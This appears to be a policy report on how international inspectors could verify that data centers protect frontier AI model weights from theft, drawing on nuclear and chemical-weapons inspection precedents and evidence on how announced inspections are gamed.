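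Suppose again that 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators are altered and inspectors check 300. With a test that detects every altered accelerator checked, the chance of finding at least one is 95 percent. If the test detects only half of them, the chance falls to 78 percent. If it detects a tenth, the chance is 26 percent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent. If only 25 accelerators are altered, even checking all 100,000 with that weakest test would give a 93 percent chance of finding at least one.

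These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test has an independent chance of success on each device. If an attacker used the same implant in every altered accelerator, a test that couldn't recognize that implant would miss them all, so *κ* would be zero and more checks would not help. Reading serial numbers and trusting a device's own status report both have this weakness, for hidden implants as well as altered firmware.

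Combining different tests is more useful than repeating one. According to Bevill and colleagues, the IAEA may use up to three measurement methods on the same group of items, and in their example the most precise method is used on the fewest items. At a data center, inspectors might similarly read thousands of serial numbers, X-ray a few dozen devices and take one or two apart.

### X-rays, electrical tests and dissection

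Inspectors can X-ray a device without opening it and compare the image with that of a device they trust, looking for an extra chip or altered wiring on the circuit board. An ordinary X-ray won't reveal changes to the circuits within a chip, which are far too small. Ansari describes a proposed security circuit that would check digital licenses with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, so a malicious circuit of that size would make up less than one two-millionth of the total.

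In an electrical test, inspectors send known signals through a device and measure its timing and power use. An added circuit may change both slightly, but ordinary differences between genuine chips can have the same effect, and a circuit that is inactive during the test may have almost no effect. Material analysis shows what a part is made of, which mainly helps inspectors detect counterfeits. Technicians can learn the most by removing a chip's layers and photographing them under a microscope, but this destroys the chip, so it suits only a very small sample.

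Most of these tests require a reference chip that inspectors can trust. If someone altered the design at the factory, the reference chip may contain the same alteration, in which case a comparison will show no difference. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the chip's other security. They would require chipmakers to protect against tampering from the design stage onward, but inspectors at a data center can't check whether chipmakers have done so.

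Their SL5 draft also requires developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check whether an accelerator blocks its host server from reading protected memory, can prove its identity, and rejects unsigned firmware. Developers must also inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The draft doesn't specify the sample size or the time between inspections. If a developer tested 300 of 100,000 accelerators and they all passed, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1,000 had a fault the tests can detect. But the acceptance tests only show that security features work, so an accelerator with a backdoor might pass all of them.

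Inspectors can read the developer's test reports, then choose a few accelerators and ask to see the tests repeated. During a training run, the host may offer spares instead of removing accelerators that are in use. Spares from the same delivery could reveal a bad batch, but not tampering after installation. The hardware, like the walls of a SCIF, is easier to inspect before everything is in place. Inspectors could test accelerators on arrival and then seal them, so that a broken seal would show later tampering.

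### Cryptographic attestation and physical attack

Attestation is the name for the kind of cryptographic proof that the SL5 draft would require from AI chips. It would let inspectors check all 100,000 accelerators instead of a sample. It generally works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that never leaves it.
2. When the chip starts, it records a digital fingerprint of its firmware.
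3. Inspectors send the chip a random number.
4. The chip uses its key to sign the number together with the fingerprint.
5. Inspectors confirm that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The draft also calls for continuous checks and a log that reveals tampering. Where attestation works, it provides much better evidence than a serial number on a label. But it covers only what the chip measures, so an extra part on the circuit board or a backdoor in the chip's circuits would not change the firmware's fingerprint.

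The proof also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could sign false answers with another machine. Scher and Thiergart call key extraction the main security issue for a related proposal, in which chips would report their location, because anyone with the key could fake the location. In 2024, they thought existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

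More recent work has not removed this doubt. Thiergart and colleagues found that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks, based partly on an August 2025 Nvidia white paper. The exclusion doesn't show that anyone has extracted a key from a particular chip, but a host keeps its chips for years, and the state behind it may have excellent laboratories. Attestation is therefore fairly good evidence that a remote hacker hasn't changed the firmware, but much weaker evidence that the host hasn't.

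The SL5 draft proposes extending tamper protection to an accelerator's cores and memory, because data there has to be unencrypted while the chip computes. A chip that detected tampering might erase its sensitive data. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether such accelerators will be available in time. Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor beside each chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would reduce performance.

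### A register of drives

Weights are stored on the drives that the training machines use, on backups, and on any drives used to carry them between sites. The SL5 draft's bandwidth cap makes it more likely that weights will be moved on drives. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" for these transfers but doesn't specify any. NIST's catalog has a group of controls for storage media, but version 0.1 of the draft adds nothing to them.

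A host should keep a register that shows each drive's serial number and location, whether it has ever held weights, who has moved it and how it left the site. Inspectors need to pick entries from the register and ask to see the drives, since some may be missing. They also need to pick drives from racks, cupboards and repair benches and look for their entries, since the host may not have registered every drive.

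The accounting equation used for plutonium can also be applied to storage drives, but not to the copies of model weights on them. If inspectors count two fewer drives than the register lists, either two drives are missing or the register is wrong.

### The missing disks at Los Alamos

American nuclear weapons laboratories have long kept registers of this kind. The Department of Energy requires strict inventory controls on classified removable media, such as disks. Its Livermore laboratory reported about 15,000 pieces in 2003. Inspectors using the sampling formula would have to check about 11,600 of them, more than three-quarters of the inventory, for a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of two pieces.

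On July 7, 2004, an inventory at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico failed to find two classified zip disks, an early type of removable disk. Staff began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). The laboratory's director stopped all but essential work on July 15, and the energy secretary then ordered the department's other sites to stop work with classified removable media from July 26. By mid-August there were reports that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

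The US Department of Energy concluded in January 2005 that two disks reported missing from Los Alamos had never existed and that someone had only recorded bar codes for them. A separate FBI investigation supported this, according to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The department still called the weaknesses it had found severe. It cut the fee of the University of California, which managed the laboratory, by $5.8 million, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks that triggered Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005).

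The inventory correctly identified two entries with no matching disks, but investigators took about six months to work out why. Inspectors on a visit of a few days would probably have learned only that two disks were unaccounted for.

Los Alamos had other gaps in its records. Ten disks were unaccounted for in a December 2003 inventory. Another item, due for destruction, was missing in May 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified Disk Is Missing at Arms Lab*. The Sun Journal reported that laboratory officials believed staff had destroyed the media in both cases without recording it. Years earlier, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets had disappeared from a guarded vault and turned up behind a copy machine, but finding them didn't show whether anyone had copied them while they were missing.

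Other sites also found gaps that summer. A complete inventory at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, showed that a floppy disk was missing (Sandia Labs, 2004). The Southeast Missourian's *Nuclear data missing from DOE office in New Mexico* reported that the nationwide inventory after the Los Alamos scare found three copies of one item unaccounted for at an office in Albuquerque. Inspectors who check a large drive register for the first time should therefore expect errors. They may learn more from how the host responds than from the number of errors. Sandia's staff reported the missing disk immediately. A host that quietly corrected its register instead would make a real theft harder to investigate.

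A register also omits copies that an employee makes without permission. One Los Alamos scientist admitted copying classified files and said he had disposed of the copies on site, but nobody ever found them. Inspectors working from the register would not have looked for them.

### Repair, removal and destruction

Drives fail regularly, and a failed drive may still contain readable data. If a site has 20,000 drives and 1 percent fail each year, staff replace about four a week. The supplier may want failed drives back under warranty, so the security plan should specify whether a drive that has held weights may ever leave the site. Inspectors can pick failures from the maintenance log and trace what happened to each drive. They can also compare purchases with failures. If the host bought 260 replacement drives after 200 failures, it should be able to show inspectors the other 60.

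Whole servers need the same attention because they often contain drives. When a server goes out for repair, the register should show that staff removed its drives first.

Destruction is difficult to verify afterwards because there may be nothing left to compare with the register. A signed certificate doesn't prove that the right drive was shredded. For chips, Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction, with surveillance equipment as a further safeguard, or that the host store old chips until they are obsolete. A host could similarly keep its failed drives in a locked room until inspectors arrive to read the serial numbers and watch the drives being shredded. But if visits were a year apart, about 200 drives would build up in that room, and they might be easier to steal than drives in a guarded data hall.

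Encryption reduces the risk from lost or stolen drives. A thief who has an encrypted drive but no key can't use the weights on it, so a missing drive may be only a record-keeping problem. To check the encryption, inspectors can choose a drive, have staff connect it to a computer that lacks the key, and confirm that the files are unreadable. They also need to know where the keys are and who can use them, because an employee with access to both a drive and its key could read the weights. Even with this information, inspectors can't rule out that someone has copied the key.

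Small undeclared media are the hardest to find. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 125 gigabytes, enough for the example model after sixteenfold compression, and no search of a data center would reliably find one. Inspectors can learn more by testing the machines and the exits. They can ask staff to plug an unregistered drive containing harmless data into a machine that can read the weights, and see whether the machine rejects it and raises an alarm. They can also have someone carry a registered drive toward the door and see whether the guards intervene.

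## What the host may withhold from inspectors

Inspectors who had timed the guards, traced the cables and opened a sample of servers would learn much of what a thief needs to know. A host can therefore object that inspection endangers the weights and ask to limit what inspectors see. Some limits would barely affect the inspection, but others would prevent inspectors from determining how secure the weights are.

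### The case against letting inspectors in

The host's argument goes like this:

1. To judge a facility's security, inspectors have to learn its layout and its weak points.
2. Some of the inspectors may work for rival states.
3. Their equipment may carry malicious software or hidden transmitters.
4. Someone may steal their reports.
5. Therefore an inspection can lower the security that it measures.

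The conclusion would still hold if only one of these problems were solved, because a loyal inspector's report is just as useful to whoever steals it, and a hidden transmitter works even if the person carrying it learns nothing.

Developers already have the same worry about outsiders who test their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which draws on the views of 39 experts, describes how developers restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Its seven categories of risk include model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The study, which Google supported, doesn't cover government inspectors, but these four risks would apply to them too. The risks would last longer with an embedded evaluator, who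 works inside the company for months.

An inspection that leaks some information may still improve security overall. Suppose a facility has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and repairs prompted by an inspection would cut this to 6 percent. If leaks from the inspection added one percentage point, the risk would still fall to 7 percent. At a facility that started at 2 percent, the repairs might cut the risk by only half a point, and the same leaks would then raise it to 2.5 percent. The objection about leaks is therefore strongest at the best-protected sites, but outsiders can't tell which sites those are without some kind of inspection.

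### Escorts

Hosts usually limit what visitors learn by escorting them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows only people with SenL-5, the highest of the five personnel clearances, to enter a Red Zone unescorted. It requires a SenL-5 holder to accompany everyone else continuously and calls for a log of everything the visitor does. The rule covers suppliers and even employees one clearance level lower, so it would cover inspectors too. An inspector could avoid an escort only by passing the company's own vetting, which would mean giving the host detailed personal information.

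The need for escorts slows an inspection down. Under the draft's two-person rule, four pairs of inspectors working in four separate zones would need eight SenL-5 holders with them. If the host could spare only two, inspectors could cover only one zone at a time, and a four-day visit would allow one day in each. The two sides should agree on the number of escorts beforehand so that a staff shortage doesn't limit how much the inspectors see.

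A senior colleague's presence may also make employees less willing to admit that they ignore an alarm. Inspectors can avoid this by holding interviews in an ordinary office, because the escort rule applies only to Red Zones. The log is harder to avoid, and it would show the host which doors, racks and records interested the inspectors. The host could then give those special attention before the next visit.

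### Who the inspectors are

Neither the host nor the international body can be sure that no inspector secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. If each member of a team of ten had a 1 percent chance of doing so, there would be nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one did.

One remedy is to let states reject individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, member states receive the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications, and say whether they accept each one. For challenge inspections, the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* also bars nationals of the accusing and inspected states from the team. However, a state could use the right to reject inspectors to keep out the most capable ones.

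Chemical weapons inspectors have the privileges and immunities of diplomats, according to guidance from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. This protects them from pressure by the host, but it also means that a host that caught an inspector copying secrets could normally do little more than expel him.

A host would probably prefer inspectors from its own country who already hold government security clearances. They could see everything and send the international body only their conclusions. This would greatly reduce the risk of spying by rivals, but those rivals would have to trust people who answer to the host's government, which may want the weights itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention rules out this arrangement for challenge inspections because it bars inspectors from the inspected state.

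A mixed team may be a reasonable compromise. Cleared inspectors from the host country could enter the few most sensitive rooms, while foreign inspectors examined the rest and decided which tests their colleagues should run. The foreign inspectors would still have to trust their colleagues' account of the results.

### Tools and reports

Inspectors may want to bring radio receivers, cable testers and X-ray equipment. A host has good reason to refuse, because any electronic device could hide a transmitter or infect a machine it is connected to. The host could supply the tools instead, but then inspectors would have to worry that a receiver had been rigged to miss one frequency.

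When a tool is cheap, choosing one at random helps inspectors guard against tampering by the host. The host could provide ten identical receivers, and inspectors could randomly pick one to use and take the other nine away to dismantle. If the host had altered only one, inspectors would have a one-in-ten chance of using it. If it had altered two or more, inspectors would dismantle at least one of them. The nine would never need to enter a Red Zone, so they would carry nothing out of it. The method depends on inspectors being able to recognize an altered receiver when they dismantle it, and it would be very expensive for X-ray machines.

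The inspectors' report would also be worth stealing. An international body could end up holding a list of the faults at every frontier developer, which would make its own offices an attractive target. Faults that staff can repair at once, such as a switched-off door alarm, matter less than weak walls or slow guards, which a thief may be able to exploit for months.

Inspectors could leave their detailed report on site, in a safe they seal, and take away only a verdict on each requirement. They could also take a digital fingerprint of the report so that the next team could check whether anybody had changed it, though this wouldn't stop the host from losing it. With the report left on site, inspectors would have trouble comparing sites or asking a specialist at home about an odd result, and member states would have to accept the verdict without seeing the evidence.

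States already tolerate similar secrecy about nuclear material. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the IAEA keeps its findings on whether countries have diverted material confidential and shares them with other member states only if the parties have agreed. GAO published only a summary of its own classified report, and didn't name the foreign sites where it described poor security.

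### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets while letting inspectors answer their question. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, an arms-control text in force in British law since 1992, gives the inspected state a right to shroud sensitive equipment. The later Chemical Weapons Convention has much fuller rules for challenge inspections.

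The host first briefs the inspectors and gives them a map of the site. It may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan that names the areas they want to enter. The two sides negotiate how much access inspectors will have to each area, which tests they will carry out, and which tasks the host's staff will do for them. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional duties on property and searches permit. It may act to protect national security, but may not use that right to conceal a violation.

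Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method they find acceptable and go further only if they need to. They may not seek or record clearly irrelevant information, and they may not keep irrelevant material they collect by accident.

The treaty lists measures that a host may take to protect its secrets. Most have a plausible equivalent at a data center.

| Measure in the treaty | Equivalent at a data center | What inspectors could miss |
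|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers | Clearing research notes from desks | Little, unless the papers include security records |
| Shrouding equipment | Covering racks or circuit boards | Serial numbers, extra parts and unexpected cables |
| Logging off computers | Turning off screens that show code or research | Current firewall rules and access settings |
| Limiting sample analysis to listed chemicals | Reporting only whether a test file got out | Why the test failed |
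| Letting inspectors choose a share of the buildings or rooms | Opening 10 of 40 equipment rooms | Faults in the other 30 |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas | Letting one person into the room that holds the encryption keys | A second opinion |

If four of 40 rooms have a serious fault and inspectors choose 10 rooms at random, the inspectors have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one room has a fault, the chance is 25 percent. Random choice at least prevents the host from steering inspectors toward its best rooms.

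A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. It could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At a data center, a host that refused to display its firewall rules could show that forbidden connections fail. If it covered a circuit board, it could leave the serial number visible. Inspectors would have to judge whether the substitute settles their concern, since a few failed connections, for example, are weaker evidence than the full list of rules.

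#### Secrets that inspectors have to see

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This works because inspectors can usually check for weapons without seeing those secrets. For example, a company can cover its computers and still show that a tank contains fertilizer. At a data center, however, some of the host's secrets are what inspectors came to check, such as where the alarms are and how fast the guards respond.

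Whether a host may withhold information should therefore depend on whether inspectors need it to judge the site's security. They don't need to read the weights, the training code, the research notes or the customers' data, so a host can withhold all of these with almost no effect on the inspection. They do need the alarm plan and the network drawings, and if the host withholds those, any approval would in effect rest on trust.

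When a host withholds information, a body that approves training runs is in a stronger position than inspectors under the chemical treaty. Those inspectors are trying to establish whether a state has done something wrong, so an incomplete inspection may leave suspicion but no proof. A developer that wants to start a training run needs a positive finding. If the host doesn't show inspectors enough to confirm a requirement, they could record that, and the body could treat it as a reason to withhold approval.

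The treaty's rules for monitoring exits would work poorly at a training facility. Inspectors may record vehicles leaving the site and inspect them under managed access, but they may not inspect people leaving or their personal cars. These rules may be adequate for bulky equipment and tanks of chemicals, but inspectors would miss a storage drive in somebody's pocket.

Negotiation also takes time. The host has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach their point of entry into the country to let them inside the perimeter, which is long enough to correct many security shortcuts. The rules remain largely untested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

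### Foreign inspection of nuclear security

Chemical weapons inspectors look for forbidden activity rather than judging how well a site is guarded. The closest precedents for foreigners judging that are in nuclear security, where the host decides whether to admit them at all.

When a state asks for a mission from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service, the agency sends a team of experts from several countries to assess whether the state's system for protecting nuclear material meets the agency's guidelines. By December 2010, the service had completed 49 missions in about 30 countries, according to GAO. Many governments have been willing to let foreigners study some of their most sensitive security. But they all asked for the missions, so their willingness is little evidence of how an unwilling host would behave.

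#### American visits to foreign sites

The United States has exported nuclear material for decades, including highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. Most of the countries that received it had to guarantee adequate protection. In 2011 GAO examined all 27 American nuclear cooperation agreements then in force and found that none gave the United States a right to verify this protection. Most provided only for review and consultation. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines make the state where the material is held entirely responsible for its security.

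American teams therefore visited when the other government let them. They made 55 visits from 1994 through 2010, with these results:

| Finding | Visits |
|---|---|
| Site met the IAEA's security guidelines | 27 |
| Site did not meet the guidelines | 21 |
| Result unknown | 7 |

Visits with unknown results include those where the team couldn't assess the site and those whose records were missing. In 44 percent of the 48 visits with known results, the teams found security below the guidelines. That figure can't be generalized to all foreign sites, because the teams gave priority to sites with the most dangerous material and considered earlier problems when choosing where to go. Still, a formal guarantee of adequate security was poor evidence that a site had it.

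In 2009 GAO visited five foreign research reactors where the United States had paid for security upgrades, and found conditions below the guidelines at four. At one reactor, staff let visitors into areas with nuclear material without searching them or their bags. At two others, the guards had never held an emergency exercise with the outside force that was supposed to help them.

The visits varied in quality. Representatives of one site described theirs as a "tour" and received no written recommendations. Officials in another country said they had learned a lot. At one research reactor, the supervisor rejected the team's findings, saying that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. An inspector of weight security would hear the same objection unless the state had accepted specific requirements beforehand.

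GAO staff experienced something like managed access when they followed up on one visit. The host didn't let them into the building that held the uranium, but they could see an armed guard outside and workers putting up a 12-foot fence. This was good evidence that the host had acted on some of the recommendations, though they learned nothing from it about the inside of the building.

In 13 of the 21 cases where a site had failed, the Americans took five years or longer to return. They aimed to visit every country with large amounts of weapons-usable American material at least once every five years, but GAO found that they had met this target for only two countries and estimated that they had missed it for 21. Another GAO report identified 11 key sites, holding more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, that no team had visited in over 20 years. GAO has since marked its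 2011 recommendation on visiting unvisited sites as implemented.

The lack of access rights explains only part of this record. The American agencies had no agreed plan for choosing sites and didn't check whether they were meeting their own target. An international body with a full right of entry could fail in the same way if it didn't schedule return visits.

The United States had more success when the other government wanted something. In two cases since 2000, a country applied to import highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site. A developer waiting for approval of a training run would have a similar reason to cooperate. The body should settle the terms of later visits before the run begins, when its bargaining power would be greatest.

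GAO recommended that the United States seek access rights in new agreements. The Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC objected that such rights were unnecessary and could damage sensitive relationships. The agreements are also reciprocal, so a right to inspect foreign sites might oblige the United States to admit foreign inspectors to its own. States negotiating over AI would likewise have to weigh access to foreign sites against opening their own, and those with the most valuable data centers would have the most to expose.

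### Who may enter or audit an AI facility today

The European Union has the broadest powers now in force. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the Act or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses may face a fine.

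Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that a draft listed model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model among the things the Commission could demand. Giving an evaluator the weights would create another place from which someone could steal them. An inspection of weight security avoids this risk because the inspectors never need a copy.

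The AI Act also requires providers of the models it considers riskiest to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A compliance check could therefore include weight security, although Article 92 mainly provides for examining models rather than visiting buildings.

Since July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, has also allowed the AI Office to conduct on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) links this power to the office's supervision of certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that a draft agreed among EU governments gave inspectors access to "premises, documents, employees and data". It isn't clear whether the power covers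 a data center that only trains models. The EU could hardly use it outside its territory without the other state's consent.

American export rules came closer to an inspection of weight security. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, published conditions for approved companies that wanted to run data centers abroad with advanced American chips. A company had to cooperate when the bureau audited its records and facilities. Each year an accredited outside assessor had to certify that the company's data centers met a demanding set of NIST controls. A company that broke the conditions could lose its approval, and with it the supply of chips.

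Some conditions dealt directly with theft. The company had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organization used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company had to restrict that interface to a few well-defined functions. A link of about 1 megabit a second could transfer the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example in six months.

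The personnel rules would be awkward for an international body. They denied unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or certain other countries. Many people who know how to protect secrets against a state learned it in government service, so the same rule would require escorts for many of the best-qualified Chinese inspectors.

These conditions are a useful model for an inspection agreement. They do not provide a dependable right of entry, because in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule that introduced them and would not enforce it in the meantime.

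Two other American measures rely on auditors. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so no auditor has access under it yet. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. The accord is voluntary, so a company could turn an auditor away from its data center without breaking the law.

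## What an announced visit misses

Even inspectors with access to every room would see a data center only on the days they were there. If the host knew when they were coming, it could prepare, so the facility might be in better order during the visit than it usually is. A five-day visit once a year would also leave most of the year unseen, since it covers only 1.4 percent of it. Inspectors who arrived unannounced once a year would see a more typical week, but they would still have no direct evidence about the other 51.

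Advance notice helps a company fix only the faults it knows about, such as a door that staff prop open or a network link that an administrator set up to save time. An intruder's program on a server would still be there when the inspectors came, because nobody at the company would know to remove it. A disloyal employee, however, would hear about the visit along with everyone else and could wait until it was over before acting.

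### How fast a finding can change

A good result from an announced visit is stronger evidence if the host would have needed a long time to correct a bad one. That time differs greatly among the checks described in earlier sections.

| Time the host needs | What inspectors check | What a good result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Walls above the ceiling tiles, cable ducts, shielding, the distance from the guard post to the data hall | The building's condition before the host heard about the visit |
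| Days | Guards on each shift, broken cameras, the location of drives and spare devices, overdue vetting interviews | What the host can arrange when it has warning |
| Minutes | Firewall rules, bandwidth caps set in software, connected cables, propped doors | The condition during the visit |

Some security measures take much longer to restore than to undo. A host might need months to install shielding around a data hall, but one badly placed cable could make it ineffective in an afternoon. If inspectors measure good shielding three weeks after announcing their visit, they can therefore be fairly sure that it was there a month ago, but less sure that it will still be effective next month.

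The same control can also belong in different rows, depending on how the developer builds it. A bandwidth cap belongs in the bottom row if it is set in software, and higher up if it is built into a component. Staff can switch a wireless part back on after inspectors leave, but they would need weeks to refit one they had removed from thousands of servers. An international body that could make only announced visits would therefore have a reason to require the version of each control that takes longer to undo, even where the other version protects the weights equally well.

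A bad result in any row is still informative when the host had notice of the visit. If a camera is still broken after the host has had three weeks to repair it, either the host doesn't know or repairs are slow, and both are worrying. Notice also doesn't let a host genuinely fill gaps in the facility's history. A host that kept no record last spring of who copied files can't create a genuine one before the inspectors arrive. It could forge one, but the forgery would have to agree with the door log, the duty roster and the memories of the staff.

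Most good results about staffing and settings from an announced visit can't be assumed to hold on an ordinary day, which is when an attacker will choose to act. They still show what the host is capable of, and a facility that can't pass with warning is unlikely to pass without it.

### The chance that a visit overlaps a breach

Rarity is easier to put into numbers. Call any period when a control is not working a breach. Suppose that a breach lasts *V* days, and that inspectors make one visit of *T* days starting on a random date. The two overlap if the visit starts up to *T* days before the breach begins, or at any time before it ends. This gives a window of *T* + *V* days in which the visit can start, so:

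chance of overlap in a year ≈ (*T* + *V*) ÷ 365

With *n* visits on independent random dates, the chance that at least one overlaps is 1 − (1 − (*T* + *V*)/365)^*n*. The table gives the results for five-day visits.

| Length of the breach | One visit a year | Four visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1.4% | 5% |
| 2 days | 2% | 7% |
| 30 days | 10% | 33% |
| 90 days | 26% | 70% |

Visits are therefore a reasonable way to find bad habits but a very poor way to catch brief events. If staff leave an improper link in place for three months, four visits will probably overlap with it. If somebody opens the link for half an hour, which is long enough to copy the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example over an ordinary data center connection, inspectors will almost certainly not be there. Even the 1.4 percent figure overstates the chance of overlap, because it counts the visit as five full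 days. Inspectors who worked eight hours a day would be on site for 40 of the year's 8,760 hours, which reduces the chance to about half a percent. If they kept office hours, they would never be there during a breach at night.

Regular visits can be more likely than randomly timed ones to overlap with a breach. If inspectors came about every 91 days, there would be only 86 days between visits, so a 90-day breach would overlap with at least one visit. But the host could predict every visit.

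All these figures assume that the host doesn't know the date of the visit. If it does, and can pause the breach, no visit will overlap with the breach. Longer or more frequent visits then only reduce the time the breach can run between them. How much notice a host needs to hide a fault depends on the fault. With three days' warning, it can disconnect an improper link or bring in extra guards, but it can't extend a wall.

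Even when a visit overlaps with a breach, inspectors have to notice the breach and recognize it as one. If they have a 50 percent chance of doing so on each overlapping visit, the chance of finding the 90-day link falls from 26 to 13 percent for one visit, and from 70 to 43 percent for four.

### How organizations respond to a known date

The calculation shows what a host could do with notice, and American air pollution rules provide unusually clear evidence of what people do with it. Many of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) monitors measure fine particles on only one day in six, and the agency publishes the dates for the whole next year. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particle pollution on the other five days. Around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties, the air was on average 1.6 percent dirtier on the unmonitored days.

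Weather or the working week can't easily explain a six-day cycle. Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to care about the dates, and found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day. At 490 sites that closed during the study, a gap of about 2.1 percent disappeared after the closure, although the official calendar continued. Pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and changed little on the others, so people had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

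The average gap of 1.6 percent is small, which suggests that most places did nothing on most days. But the gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when its air had been clean. Local governments seem to have played a part, since they were about 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. The 7 percent figure matters more for an international body, because a developer that expects to fail an inspection has much more reason to prepare for it than one whose security comfortably meets the plan.

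Publishing the dates distorted the results even though the monitors ran on about 60 days a year, far more often than inspectors could plausibly visit a data center. More frequent monitoring did help. Around sites monitored every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and could have been chance, although Zou found signs of a response at some of them. The gap may have been smaller there because cleaning up every three days is too much trouble.

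#### Nursing homes

Inspections of American nursing homes are closer to a security visit, because a team comes to the building for several days. The visits must be unannounced and no more than 15 months apart. Inspectors check staffing and care, and a bad result can lead to fines and fewer patients. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, matched daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 with inspection dates at more than 15,000 homes. They compared each home's staffing on the days around an inspection with its usual staffing for that year, month and day of the week.

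| Measure | Change on the day of the largest response |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by nurses | Up 8.0% |
| Hours worked by nurse assistants | Up 3.4% |
| Hours worked by all staff | Up 5.9% |
| New patients admitted | Down 9% |
| Patients discharged who returned within two weeks | Up 4% |

Staffing peaked on the day before the inspection ended and was back to normal or slightly below on the day after it ended. Almost all the extra hours from nurses and their assistants came from the homes' own employees, who seem to have worked extra shifts. The increase was larger at homes with more to gain, namely for-profit homes and those with poor earlier ratings, and in areas where more staff were available.

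It isn't clear how much of this happened before the inspectors arrived. Chen and Dillender quote newspaper reports that nursing homes often know when to expect an inspection. Physician's Weekly reports that a study by Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski found that staffing rose in the week before an inspection. But Chen and Dillender warn that the recorded start dates are unreliable, so some days that appear to be before the inspection may have been part of it. They did find indirect signs of preparation, in that temporary discharges and vaccinations, which are most useful to arrange in advance, peaked earlier than staffing did.

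If homes responded only after inspectors had walked in, unannounced visits would be less informative, because a host can call in extra people by the second morning of a visit that lasts several days. Data center staff could close propped doors and restore firewall rules while visitors sign in at the gate. The first hour of an unannounced visit would therefore give the best evidence about conditions that staff can change within minutes.

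#### Guards who knew the test

A host can also benefit from learning what inspectors will test. On June 26, 2003, the Y-12 weapons complex tested its guards against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. When the guards won all four, the government's site manager became suspicious and asked for an inquiry.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards taking part in the test had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both said this had not affected what they did or told others. The inspectors who watched the same simulations thought certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. After the first attack, word of the order of the other three spread among the lower ranks. Nobody can know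 how the guards would have done without this information, since the computer's prediction could have been wrong. The inquiry concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

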